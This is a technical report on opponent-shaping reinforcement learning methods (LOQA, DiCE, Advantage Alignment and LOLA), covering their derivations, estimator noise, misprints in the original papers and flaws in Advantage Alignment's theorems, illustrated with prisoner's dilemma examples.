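Retaliation is easier to learn than rewarding cooperation, because defecting always earns the agent one more point than cooperating. A naive learner therefore lowers $p$. Starting from $p=q=0.5$, a small increase in $p$ loses the agent 0.27 points a round per unit of $p$, because the modelled opponent cooperates 27 per cent of the time. But through the softmax, the same increase makes the opponent cooperate more often, which gains the agent about 0.75 points a round per unit. The agent therefore does better by raising $p$ and lowering $q$, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

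In the bottom row, the modelled opponent still defects 28 per cent of the time, although a best response to tit-for-tat at this discount would never defect. A softmax can't give any action a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Aghajohari and colleagues give this as one reason their trained agents come close to tit-for-tat without reaching it.

### The update

An ordinary policy gradient treats the opponent's action probabilities as independent of $\theta^1$. LOQA puts the modelled policy $\hat\pi^2$ into the trajectory's probability in place of the real one, so two factors in each step now contain $\theta^1$. Taking the logarithm, differentiating, and replacing the full return with the agent's advantage gives

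$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\,(g_t+h_t)\right],$$

where $g_t=\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)$ gives the ordinary policy gradient and $h_t=\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t|s_t)$ gives the shaping term. This is the update from Best Response Shaping with the softmax in place of the detective. The agent can now influence the modelled opponent only by changing how much its actions earn. (The LOQA paper prints the formula without $\gamma^t$, a common simplification in practice.)

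The derivation averages over games against an opponent that follows $\hat\pi^2$, but the program records games against the real opponent, which follows $\pi^2$. Aghajohari and colleagues make this switch in the last line of their derivation and don't correct for it. If the real opponent defects more often than the softmax predicts, the shaping term gives defections more weight than the derivation does. Replacing the return with the advantage is also exact only if the two policies agree. Subtracting the average value from the return normally leaves the gradient unchanged because the derivatives of the log-probabilities average to zero, but this requires the actions to come from the policy being differentiated, $\hat\pi^2$, and here they come from $\pi^2$.

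### Which Q-values does LOQA differentiate?

Write $Q^2_b$ for the opponent's Q-value for action $b$ in state $s_t$, and $\hat\pi^2_b$ for the modelled probability of that action. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax brings in the Q-values of all the opponent's actions:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2_{b_t}=\big(1-\hat\pi^2_{b_t}\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2_{b_t}-\sum_{b\ne b_t}\hat\pi^2_b\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2_b.$$

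A recorded game contains evidence about only one of them, the action $b_t$ that the opponent took. LOQA estimates that action's Q-value from what the opponent went on to earn:

$$\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r^2(s_k,a_k,b_k).$$

The paper defines this estimate as an average over many games that continue from $s_t$. In practice, the program uses only the game it has already recorded, which avoids the extra simulations that Best Response Shaping runs for its detective.

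The agent's later actions helped to produce these rewards, so the REINFORCE argument applies to them:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}r^2(s_k,a_k,b_k)\sum_{t<j\le k}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_j|s_j).$$

The sum leaves out the agent's action at step $t$ because the agent chose it without seeing $b_t$, so it can't be a reward or a punishment for $b_t$. The LOQA paper's version also leaves out $j=k$, the same mistake as in its gradient of the value. The omission would do more damage here, because when the agent retaliates at step $t+1$, the opponent loses its 2 points in that same round, and the printed formula doesn't attribute that loss to the retaliation.

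For the actions that the opponent didn't take, LOQA uses a *critic*, a network trained to predict Q-values. The agent's policy influences the critic only indirectly, through the games in its training data. As Duque and colleagues explain, there is no direct dependence on $\theta^1$ for the program to differentiate, so LOQA treats these Q-values as constants. The modelled probability becomes

$$\tilde\pi^2(b_t|s_t)=\frac{e^x}{e^x+K},$$

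where $x$ is the estimate $\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)$ and $K$ is the sum of the exponentials of the critic's Q-values for the other actions, which is constant. The logarithm of this probability is $x-\log(e^x+K)$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $1-e^x/(e^x+K)$. The fraction is $\tilde\pi^2$ itself, so

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\tilde\pi^2(b_t|s_t)=\big(1-\tilde\pi^2(b_t|s_t)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t).$$

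The factor in front is small when the model already assigns the action a probability close to 1. Raising the Q-value of an action with a probability of 99 per cent can hardly make the opponent choose it more often.

How much does LOQA lose by holding the other Q-values constant? A calculation with two actions (again not from the papers) gives some idea. Assume the opponent really does follow the softmax, cooperates with probability $y$, and makes the agent better off by $\Delta$ when it cooperates. Averaged over the opponent's two possible actions, and ignoring noise in the return, the full softmax gradient gives a shaping term of

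$$y(1-y)\,\Delta\,\big(\nabla Q^2_C-\nabla Q^2_D\big),$$

and LOQA's version gives

$$y(1-y)\,\Delta\,\big((1-y)\nabla Q^2_C-y\,\nabla Q^2_D\big).$$

At $y=1/2$, LOQA's term is half the size of the full one and points in the same direction. The term mainly makes defection less rewarding when the opponent mostly cooperates, and mainly makes cooperation more rewarding when the opponent mostly defects. Both effects encourage reciprocity.

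However, LOQA's estimate is distorted in a way that gives the agent some incentive for harshness that doesn't influence a cooperative opponent's policy. If the agent becomes harsher in a way that lowers both of the opponent's Q-values equally, the true softmax stays the same, but the estimate still favours the change whenever $y$ is above 1/2.

### DiCE and the noise in sampled returns

A recorded reward is just a number. Software that differentiates automatically would find no trace of $\theta^1$ in it and would return a gradient of zero. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, solved this with an operator that they call MagicBox. Applied to a set $\mathcal W$ of randomly drawn actions, it is

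$$\square(\mathcal W)=\exp\big(\tau-\bot(\tau)\big),\qquad \tau=\sum_{w\in\mathcal W}\log p(w;\theta),$$

where $\bot$ instructs the software to treat its contents as a constant. The two copies of $\tau$ have the same value, so $\square$ always equals 1. Only one copy has a derivative, and differentiating $\square$ gives the sum of $\nabla\log p$ over the actions, as the REINFORCE estimator requires.

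To make $\hat Q^2$ differentiable, the program multiplies each of the opponent's rewards by $\square$ of the agent's actions that could have influenced it. A reward of −3 stays −3, but its gradient becomes −3 times the sum of $\nabla\log\pi^1$ over those actions. Because the return appears inside an exponential, LOQA needs both its value and its gradient to be right. A *surrogate loss*, which is more commonly used, has the right gradient but a meaningless value.

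Foerster and colleagues designed DiCE for second and higher derivatives, which can be wrong when computed from surrogate losses. LOQA needs only a first derivative of the return. They demonstrated DiCE mainly with a version of LOLA that differentiates through several of the opponent's learning steps. This version learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with batches of 64 games, while the original LOLA needed about 4,000.

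Aghajohari and colleagues report that the plain REINFORCE estimate of this derivative was so noisy that LOQA performed poorly. For example, in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma=0.96$ and two players who move at random, the opponent's return from the start averages about −33, with a standard deviation of about 4. Plain REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for an early action by the whole return that follows it, even though that action by itself changed the opponent's reward by only 2 points. The program has to average over many games before the action's effect emerges.

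DiCE allows for a *baseline*, a typical return that the program subtracts. In this example that would remove the −33 but leave the spread of 4. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, went further by making the method work with advantages. They start from the fact that each reward equals the return from that step minus the discounted return from the next, $r_k=R_k-\gamma R_{k+1}$. Write $\square_k$ for the operator applied to the agent's actions from $t+1$ to $k$, with $\square_t=1$, and $R^2_k$ for the opponent's return from step $k$. Substituting and collecting terms turns the differentiable return into

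$$R^2_t+\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}\big(\square_k-\square_{k-1}\big)R^2_k.$$

The difference in brackets always equals zero, and its gradient is $\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k|s_k)$. An accurate advantage can replace $R^2_k$ in the sum without changing the average gradient, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A^2_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k|s_k).$$

The weight on each of the agent's actions is now the opponent's advantage at that step alone. With random players in the prisoner's dilemma, this weight is between −1.5 and 1.5 instead of around −33.

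This method can reduce noise but add systematic error, because an inaccurate critic gives inaccurate advantages. LOQA relies heavily on its critics. It estimates the agent's advantage as $r^1_t+\gamma V^1(s_{t+1})-V^1(s_t)$, which uses one observed reward and the critic's estimate of all later rewards. Of the estimators that Farquhar and colleagues compare, this one has the least noise, but it also had a large bias in small random test problems where they deliberately corrupted the value function.

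Loaded DiCE reduces the noise in the gradient of $\hat Q^2$ but doesn't change the value of $\hat Q^2$, which is still the return from a single game. That value also determines the factor $1-\tilde\pi^2$. In the random 50-round game, the factor for an opening defection should be 0.27, but it falls to 0.007 if the opponent's return happens to be 4 points above average and rises to 0.95 if the return is 4 points below. Games that go badly for the opponent by chance would therefore count for far more than games that go well.

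The pseudocode in the LOQA paper weights the agent's actions by the agent's own advantages, but this derivation calls for the opponent's. This is almost certainly a misprint. Duque and colleagues use the opponent's advantage when they restate LOQA's shaping term. With the agent's own advantages, the shaping term in a prisoner's dilemma between random players would push the agent to defect after cooperation and cooperate after defection, the opposite of tit-for-tat.

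Another line in LOQA's printed version uses $\lambda$ differently from Loaded DiCE. In Loaded DiCE, $\lambda$ reduces the influence of earlier actions on higher derivatives and has no effect on first derivatives. In LOQA's version, $\lambda$ appears to be set to 0.9, which would enlarge the intended gradient by a tenth and add some noise that averages out if the critic is accurate.

The paper lists a "2-step" method for the prisoner's dilemma agents instead of Loaded DiCE. This method presumably differentiates through only two steps of the opponent's rewards. Two steps are enough to capture tit-for-tat, because the punishment comes one round after the defection.

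### The training loop

Each iteration begins with a batch of complete games, in which the program records the states, the actions and both players' rewards.

The program then updates a critic for each player. It moves $Q^2(s_t,b_t)$ towards $r^2_t+\gamma Q^2(s_{t+1},b_{t+1})$, the observed reward plus the discounted predicted value of the opponent's next action, and does the same for the agent's critic. The predictions on the right come from a slowly changing copy of the critic, so the targets don't shift sharply with each update. This trains the critic to estimate an action's value if the players keep their current policies. The modelled opponent therefore considers changing one action at a time and assumes its later play will stay the same, while a best-responding opponent would plan the rest of the game.

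Using the critics, the program computes the advantages, and then updates the agent's policy. For each step of each game it calculates $\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)$ from the recorded rewards, puts it into the softmax with the critic's values for the other actions, and adds

$$A^1_t\Big(\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)+\log\tilde\pi^2(b_t|s_t)\Big)$$

to a running total. Differentiating the total gives the update. The method needs the opponent's rewards for this, and the main algorithm also assumes access to the opponent's actual Q-function, although an agent could use its own estimate instead.

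The discount factor determines how much delayed retaliation affects the Q-values. The LOQA paper gives two values for the Coin Game, 0.7 in the main text and 0.96 in the list of settings. If an agent takes five moves to punish a theft, the punishment counts for 17 per cent of its immediate value at 0.7 and for 82 per cent at 0.96.

Both games are symmetric, so LOQA trains by self-play, with one network playing both sides. It uses self-play only to supply an opponent, and each player's loss is based on that player's own advantages. In Best Response Shaping, by contrast, the self-play term amounted to training on a shared reward.

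In the Coin Game, LOQA draws opponents uniformly at random from an agent replay buffer, which can hold 10,000 earlier versions of the agent and gains a new one every 10 training steps. Aghajohari and colleagues trained for 6,000 iterations, so the buffer would have received only about 600 agents and would never have filled up. By the end of training, a typical opponent dates from about halfway through the run. These old agents no longer learn, but the shaping term doesn't require this because it takes the opponent's response from the softmax. The buffer adds variety and makes training steadier because its contents change slowly. The agents also learned without it, but they cooperated less with each other and were easier to exploit.

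In the prisoner's dilemma runs, which used no buffer, Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that once both players always cooperated and the games contained no defections, the agents gradually became less likely to retaliate. LOQA learns only from recorded games, so it can reinforce a threat only when the opponent defects and the agent responds. In the tree search that Best Response Shaping used for the same game, the agent still got credit for threats it never had to carry out.

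## How does Advantage Alignment turn shaping into a product of advantages?

LOQA builds a softmax for every step of a recorded game and differentiates through the sampled return inside it. In Advantage Alignment, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Duque and colleagues derived the gradient analytically and found that most of this computation is unnecessary. The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which the weight on each of the agent's actions includes the sum of the agent's past advantages multiplied by the opponent's current advantage.

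### Two assumptions about the opponent

The paper assumes that every player learns to maximise its own value. It also assumes that the opponent's action probabilities rise exponentially with its Q-values:

$$\hat\pi^2(b|s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^2(s,b)\big)}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{b'}\exp\big(\beta Q^2(s,b')\big).$$

This is LOQA's softmax with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets how strongly the opponent prefers better actions. At $\beta=0$ the opponent picks at random, and at a very large $\beta$ it almost always picks its best action. In the final formula, $\beta$ becomes the *alignment weight*, the coefficient on the shaping term.

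The algebra needs only the softmax. The assumption that players maximise their value explains why shaping should work on a real opponent. When the agent changes what the opponent's actions earn, an opponent that is trying to earn more will change its behaviour, while one that follows a fixed script won't.

### The derivation

LOQA's shaping term, before any shortcuts, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t|s_t)\right],$$

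and the logarithm of the softmax splits in two:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t|s_t)=\beta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)-\nabla_{\theta^1}\log Z(s_t).$$

The second part comes from the normalising sum $Z$ and depends on the state but not on the opponent's action. The agent's advantages average to zero in every state because $V^1$ is the average of $Q^1$. They still average to zero when multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the state, so the $Z$ part disappears. This step is exact if the advantages are accurate, even when the real opponent doesn't follow the softmax.

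LOQA kept part of $Z$ and got a distorted gradient. In the earlier calculation with two actions, the opponent cooperated with probability $y$ and its cooperation was worth $\Delta$ to the agent. The agent's advantage is then $(1-y)\Delta$ when the opponent cooperates and $-y\Delta$ when it defects. Weighting each Q-value's gradient by the advantage and by how often the action occurs gives

$$y(1-y)\,\Delta\,\big(\nabla Q^2_C-\nabla Q^2_D\big),$$

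which is the full softmax gradient, up to the factor $\beta$. Lowering both of the opponent's Q-values equally no longer gains the agent anything, as it could under LOQA's estimate. If the real opponent cooperates more or less often than the softmax predicts, only the size of the term changes.

The next step is to differentiate the opponent's Q-value,

$$Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t,b_t}\left[r^2_t+\gamma V^2(s_{t+1})\right],$$

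where the subscript limits the average to games in which the opponent plays $b_t$ in state $s_t$. This average runs over the agent's simultaneous action $a_t$. The agent's policy therefore affects the opponent's current reward and the next state as well as everything later. The derivation ignores the immediate effects and keeps only the agent's later actions:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)\approx\mathbb{E}_{s_t,b_t}\left[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A^2_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k|s_k)\right].$$

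As in LOQA, $a_t$ can't be a response to $b_t$, but it can change which action is best for the opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The more likely the agent is to go straight, the more attractive swerving becomes to the opponent, even if they play only once. The approximate gradient omits this effect because a single round has no later actions.

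In the prisoner's dilemma, ignoring the effect on the current reward doesn't change the gradient. The agent's defection lowers the opponent's reward by 2 points whatever the opponent does, so it lowers both Q-values equally and the effect cancels out for the same reason as $Z$. In the negotiation game that Duque and colleagues also studied, each player's share depends on both proposals at once, so ignoring the effect changes the gradient.

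An earlier version of the paper instead wrote the opponent's Q-values as $Q^2(s_t,a_t,b_t)$, with the agent's action already fixed, so the current reward didn't depend on the agent's policy. The normalising sum then also depends on $a_t$ and no longer cancels, and the paper dropped it as an approximation. That version also requires the opponent to react to an action it hasn't seen.

The remaining approximation is in how the program estimates the average inside the Q-value's gradient. Strictly, this requires new games that start from $s_t$, with the opponent playing $b_t$ and the agent drawing a fresh action. The program instead uses the rest of the game it has already recorded, where the agent's actual move $a_t$ influences both the advantage $A^1_t$ and what happens next, so the two are no longer independent.

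When two players in the prisoner's dilemma act at random, the agent's advantage is 0.5 if both cooperate and 1.5 if the agent defects while the opponent cooperates. The exact derivation would use the average, 1, in both cases, because only the opponent's cooperation should count. With the recorded game, the agent's incentive to be kind is instead three times as strong after exploiting a cooperative opponent as after cooperating with it. The incentive still has the right direction, and the difference averages out for an agent that remembers only the opponent's moves, but an agent that remembers its own moves can learn the uneven pattern.

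### The discount factors

Substituting the approximate gradient into the shaping term multiplies $\gamma^t$ by $\gamma^{k-t}$, which leaves $\gamma^k$:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\sum_{k>t}\gamma^kA^1_tA^2_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k|s_k)\right].$$

Here $t$ is the earlier step and $k$ the later one. Grouping the terms by the agent's action, and swapping the two letters so that $t$ is the step of that action, gives

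$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

The past advantages add up without any discount between them because two effects cancel exactly. The agent cares more about the opponent's early actions, but a punishment at step $t$ influences those actions less because the opponent discounts it over a longer wait.

The ICLR version of Duque and colleagues prints a different weighting:

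$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

The extra factors appear to be slips. The derivation first indexes the later steps from zero, then renumbers them from $t+1$ but leaves the exponent unchanged. When it regroups the sum, it also changes the inner exponent from $k$ to $t-k$. The earlier version of the paper has the correct $\gamma^k$.

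The printed formula multiplies each pair of advantages by an additional $\gamma^{t-k+1}$. With $\gamma=0.9$, retaliation in the next round keeps 81 per cent of its proper weight, and retaliation ten rounds later keeps 31 per cent. This may not be bad in practice, because old advantages often have little to do with the agent's current choice and mainly add noise. The paper also mentions the aim of keeping the growing sum in check.

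For their experiments, they replaced the discounting with a simpler rule:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\frac{1}{1+t}\Big(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

This treats all past advantages equally, as the derivation does, and the division turns their total into something close to an average. The authors write that it "considers more terms in the future and works better in practice". It does give more weight than the printed formula to pairs of steps that are far apart, but it makes shaping weaker in short games than the correct weighting would. In the last round of a 16-round game with $\gamma=0.9$, the factor in front is 0.06 instead of 0.21, and the simpler rule gives the larger factor only from about the 34th step. The paper's settings for the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game list a separate discount factor of 0.9 for Advantage Alignment, which this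 formula doesn't use, so the exact weighting in those runs is uncertain.

### The four sign cases

The product of advantages can make the agent's current action more or less likely, depending on two signs.

| Agent's past advantages, added up | Opponent's current advantage | Effect on the agent's current action | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
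| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

When the game has gone well for the agent, the shaping term favours actions that help the opponent over actions that hurt it. When the game has gone badly, the preference reverses. The opponent's returns therefore rise after it treats the agent well and fall after it treats the agent badly, which shifts its Q-values towards actions that benefit the agent.

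The agent's advantage in the formula comes from earlier steps, but the earlier version of the paper explains these cases as if both advantages belonged to the same action. On that reading, the spiteful case is puzzling, because the agent becomes more likely to do something that hurts both players. The earlier version calls this counterintuitive and compares it to mutually assured destruction. With the timing included, the spiteful case in the prisoner's dilemma is the agent defecting after the opponent has defected, which gains the agent a point in that round. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Duque and colleagues include the timing, saying that mutually beneficial actions become more likely when the interaction so far has been positive.

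The cases are also less separate than their names suggest. The cooperative and empathetic cases both teach the agent to help an opponent who has helped it, one by reinforcing kind actions and the other by discouraging unkind ones. The vengeful and spiteful cases both teach it to retaliate against an opponent who has harmed it, one by reinforcing unkind actions and the other by discouraging kind ones.

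### A game worked through

The shaping term and the ordinary policy gradient both multiply $\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)$, so they combine into a single policy gradient with a *modified advantage*:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\Big(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

Suppose two untrained players each cooperate at random half the time. No round affects the next, so a player's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of −1.5. The table shows five rounds of this game with $\beta=1$ (again not an example from the papers). The last three columns give the modified advantage under the weighting derived above, the printed weighting at $\gamma=0.9$, and the $1/(1+t)$ rule.

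| Round $t$ | Agent, opponent | $A^1_t$ | $A^2_t$ | Agent's past total | $A^*_t$, derived | $A^*_t$, printed | $A^*_t$, $1/(1+t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 1 | D, C | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3.75 | 3.32 | 2.63 |
| 2 | C, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 | C, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 4 | D, C | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

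The agent defects against a cooperating opponent twice, in rounds 1 and 4. A naive learner would reinforce both defections equally, by 1.5. The derived weighting changes the first value to 3.75, because that defection comes right after the opponent's defection, and the second to 0, because the opponent has been cooperating. Had the agent cooperated instead, the modified advantage would have been −0.25 in round 1 and 1 in round 4.

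By round 2 the past total is back to zero because the agent has lost 1.5 and regained it, so the shaping term neither rewards nor punishes the opponent in that round. Part of the gain came from the agent's own defection and the rest from the opponent's cooperation, but the formula counts both.

Averaged over the opponent's simultaneous move, cooperation has a modified advantage of $-\tfrac12+\beta S$ and defection has $\tfrac12-\beta S$, where $S$ is the agent's past total. The update therefore favours cooperation once the agent has been treated well enough for $\beta S$ to exceed 1/2. The $1/(1+t)$ rule shrinks $S$ to roughly an average, so it needs a larger $\beta$ for the same effect. This is why the unprovoked defection in round 4 still scores 1.20.

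The right $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the ordinary part of $A^*_t$ ten times larger but the shaping part a hundred times larger, because the shaping part multiplies two advantages. This makes values of $\beta$ hard to compare across games. Duque and colleagues used 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3 in the negotiation game.

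### Errors in the critics

The program estimates both players' advantages with *generalised advantage estimation*, which combines observed rewards with predictions from a critic for each player. The total of the agent's past advantages averages zero when the critics are accurate. Consistently overestimating or underestimating the agent's returns skews this total and biases the shaping term.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that this bias helps. A critic lags behind an improving policy and underestimates its returns, so the agent's outcomes look better than expected and the past total is positive on average. A constant positive total makes the agent favour whatever benefits the other players, as training on the summed reward would. The bias fades as the critic catches up, but they argue that its early effect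 keeps agents from settling into mutual defection.

The argument depends on the direction of the critic's errors. A newly initialised critic usually predicts values near zero, while every reward in the prisoner's dilemma is zero or negative. The agent's early outcomes would then be worse than the critic predicted, and the same bias would push the agent to harm the opponent. A similar problem could arise whenever returns fall, for example while both players are learning to defect.

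### The proximal and many-player versions

Since shaping now only changes a number that multiplies the agent's own log-probability, it can go into any algorithm that uses advantages. *Proximal Advantage Alignment* puts it into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that takes several gradient steps on the same recorded games and limits how far the policy can move. Let $\rho_t$ be the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The objective is

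$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\Big\{\rho_tA^*_t,\;\operatorname{clip}\big(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon\big)A^*_t\Big\}\right],$$

where clip replaces any $\rho_t$ outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, the program stops reinforcing an action once it has become 20 per cent more likely than it was when the game took place. An action with a negative $A^*_t$ gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. The limits apply to the agent's total update, so a large product of advantages from one unusual game can't change the policy too much.

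With more than two players, the derivation gives one shaping term for each opponent, and all of them contain the same past total. Player $i$'s modified advantage becomes

$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\Big(\sum_{k<t}A^i_k\Big)\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t.$$

(The papers print this with the same extra discount factors as the two-player formula.) Computing it takes one critic per player and a sum.

The formula adds up the agent's gains and losses without tracking which player caused them. Suppose one player's action gains the agent 1 point and another's loses it 1 point. These cancel out, and the shaping term gives the agent no reason to treat the players differently. If the second player's action had lost it 3 points, the total would be negative and the agent would learn to punish both. This happens because the formula uses the recorded game in place of the nested average. The exact gradient would pair each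 opponent's action with what that action alone was worth to the agent, so the agent would learn to reward the first player and punish the second.

Duque and colleagues tried the plain and proximal versions on most of their tasks. The plain version worked better in the Coin Game and the negotiation game, and the proximal version worked better in Commons Harvest Open, where seven players gather apples and each sees only an image of its surroundings. The settings for the prisoner's dilemma don't specify a version. The 2026 paper uses the proximal version, with the printed discounting, in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts Advantage Alignment to language models, with several changes.

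### Continuous actions

LOQA's softmax needs a Q-value for every action the opponent could have taken. This is easy with two or four actions, but a proposal in the negotiation game can be any number between 0 and 5. The sum $Z$ then becomes an integral over all possible proposals, which Duque and colleagues describe as intractable.

Advantage Alignment does not compute this integral because $Z$ has already dropped out. It also needs no Q-values for actions that nobody took, because each critic only predicts the value of a state and the advantages follow from the recorded rewards. The policy must allow sampling a continuous action and computing its probability density. In the negotiation game, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the program samples a number from that distribution and squashes it into the range from 0 to 5.

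LOQA's shortcut of differentiating only one Q-value would also have led to this formula. When there are infinitely many possible actions, a single action contributes nothing to the integral, so LOQA's factor $1-\tilde\pi^2$ becomes 1 and its shaping term becomes the same as Advantage Alignment's.

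## Do the theorems about Advantage Alignment hold?

Duque and colleagues state three theorems about their formula: LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment (Theorem 1), LOQA is too (Theorem 2), and Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria (Theorem 3). A line-by-line check of the proofs, done for this report rather than taken from a published critique, supports only Theorem 2. No policy can meet the condition in Theorem 1, and its proof follows the wrong term, although a similar result is true. Theorem 3 is false for equilibria in which the players randomise.

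### Theorem 1 and the term that LOLA dropped

According to Theorem 1, LOLA's update is an ordinary policy gradient plus the shaping term

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}d_{k-t}\,\gamma^{k-t}A^1_k\,A^2_{k-t}\Big)\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is the opponent's learning rate, and $d_{k-t}$ is the discounted frequency of the state and actions at step $k-t$. Like Advantage Alignment, the formula multiplies the two players' advantages, but it pairs them oddly. For the agent's action at step 5, one of the products is the agent's advantage at step 7 times the opponent's advantage at step 2, because 7 − 5 = 2. Advantage Alignment would instead multiply the agent's advantages from before step 5 by the opponent's advantage at step 5.

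To see where this comes from, start with what LOLA maximises. For a small imagined step $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, the agent's value after the step is approximately

$$V^1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1.$$

Both gradients in the product depend on the agent's parameters, so differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ gives two second-order terms:

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\;+\;\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

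The left-hand one is LOLA's shaping term. It measures how the agent's policy changes the opponent's learning step, and whether that change helps the agent. The right-hand one, the look-ahead term, takes the opponent's step as given and adapts the agent to the policy the opponent will have after that step.

Foerster and colleagues kept the shaping term and dropped the look-ahead term because they wanted LOLA to focus on influencing the opponent's learning. The proof of Theorem 1 does the opposite. It also attributes to them an estimator for $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ that uses the agent's rewards, but the one they published is for $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ and uses the opponent's rewards. This may have started as a slip, since swapping the two players' superscripts in the second-order term would give LOLA's term.

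The two terms have very different effects. In the toy prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the agent cooperates with probability $p$ after cooperation and $q$ after defection, and the opponent cooperates with probability $y$. With all three at 1/2, the full LOLA gradient with respect to $p$ was $-\tfrac12+5\eta$. The shaping term contributes $4\eta$ of this and the look-ahead term $\eta$.

An agent with only the look-ahead term can't learn reciprocity here, however large $\eta$ is. It treats the opponent's new cooperation rate $y'$ as fixed, so its slopes are $-y'$ for $p$ and $-(1-y')$ for $q$. Neither can be positive, so the agent drifts towards defection as a naive learner does.

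*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* tests this variant under the name LookAhead. LookAhead agents mostly defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat. The proof of Theorem 1 therefore applies to a method that doesn't learn to cooperate.

### A condition that no policy can meet

Theorem 1 also requires the gradients $\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(b|s)$, one for every state and action, to form an *orthonormal basis*, so each gradient has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. A gradient step that makes one action more likely in one state would then not change the log-probability of any other action in that state, or of any action in other states.

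Probabilities rule this out. In any state the opponent's action probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero:

$$\sum_b\pi^2(b|s)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(b|s)=0.$$

With two actions, the two gradients must point in opposite directions (or both be zero), so they can't be at right angles. The same equation makes the gradients linearly dependent for any number of actions, and orthonormal vectors are never linearly dependent. Therefore, no differentiable policy satisfies the condition, not even a table with separate entries for each state.

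The error is in the lemma that precedes the theorem, which states that a small gradient step changes an action's probability in proportion to $\pi(a|s)^2A(a|s)$. For example, a player might cooperate 80 per cent of the time, with an advantage of 0.2 for cooperating and −0.8 for defecting. The lemma then implies that the probability of cooperating rises by 0.128 units and the probability of defecting falls by 0.032, so the two would no longer add up to 1.

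A weaker condition would only require that learning in one state not change behaviour in the others. Tables satisfy this, but neural networks don't, because the same weights determine what the player does in every state. The networks are also far too small to keep the states separate. In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma where players remember the full history, they can face about 1.4 billion different histories. Duque and colleagues used a recurrent unit with a hidden size of 64 for this game, which implies roughly 25,000 weights. A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so almost all of these histories have to share directions in weight space. This sharing also lets a network apply what it learned in one situation to another.

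### Four products become three

The proof has a further problem, which is independent of the choice of term. A reward at step $t$ depends on everything that both players have done up to then, so the second-order estimator multiplies two sums. Duque and colleagues regroup this product using the identity

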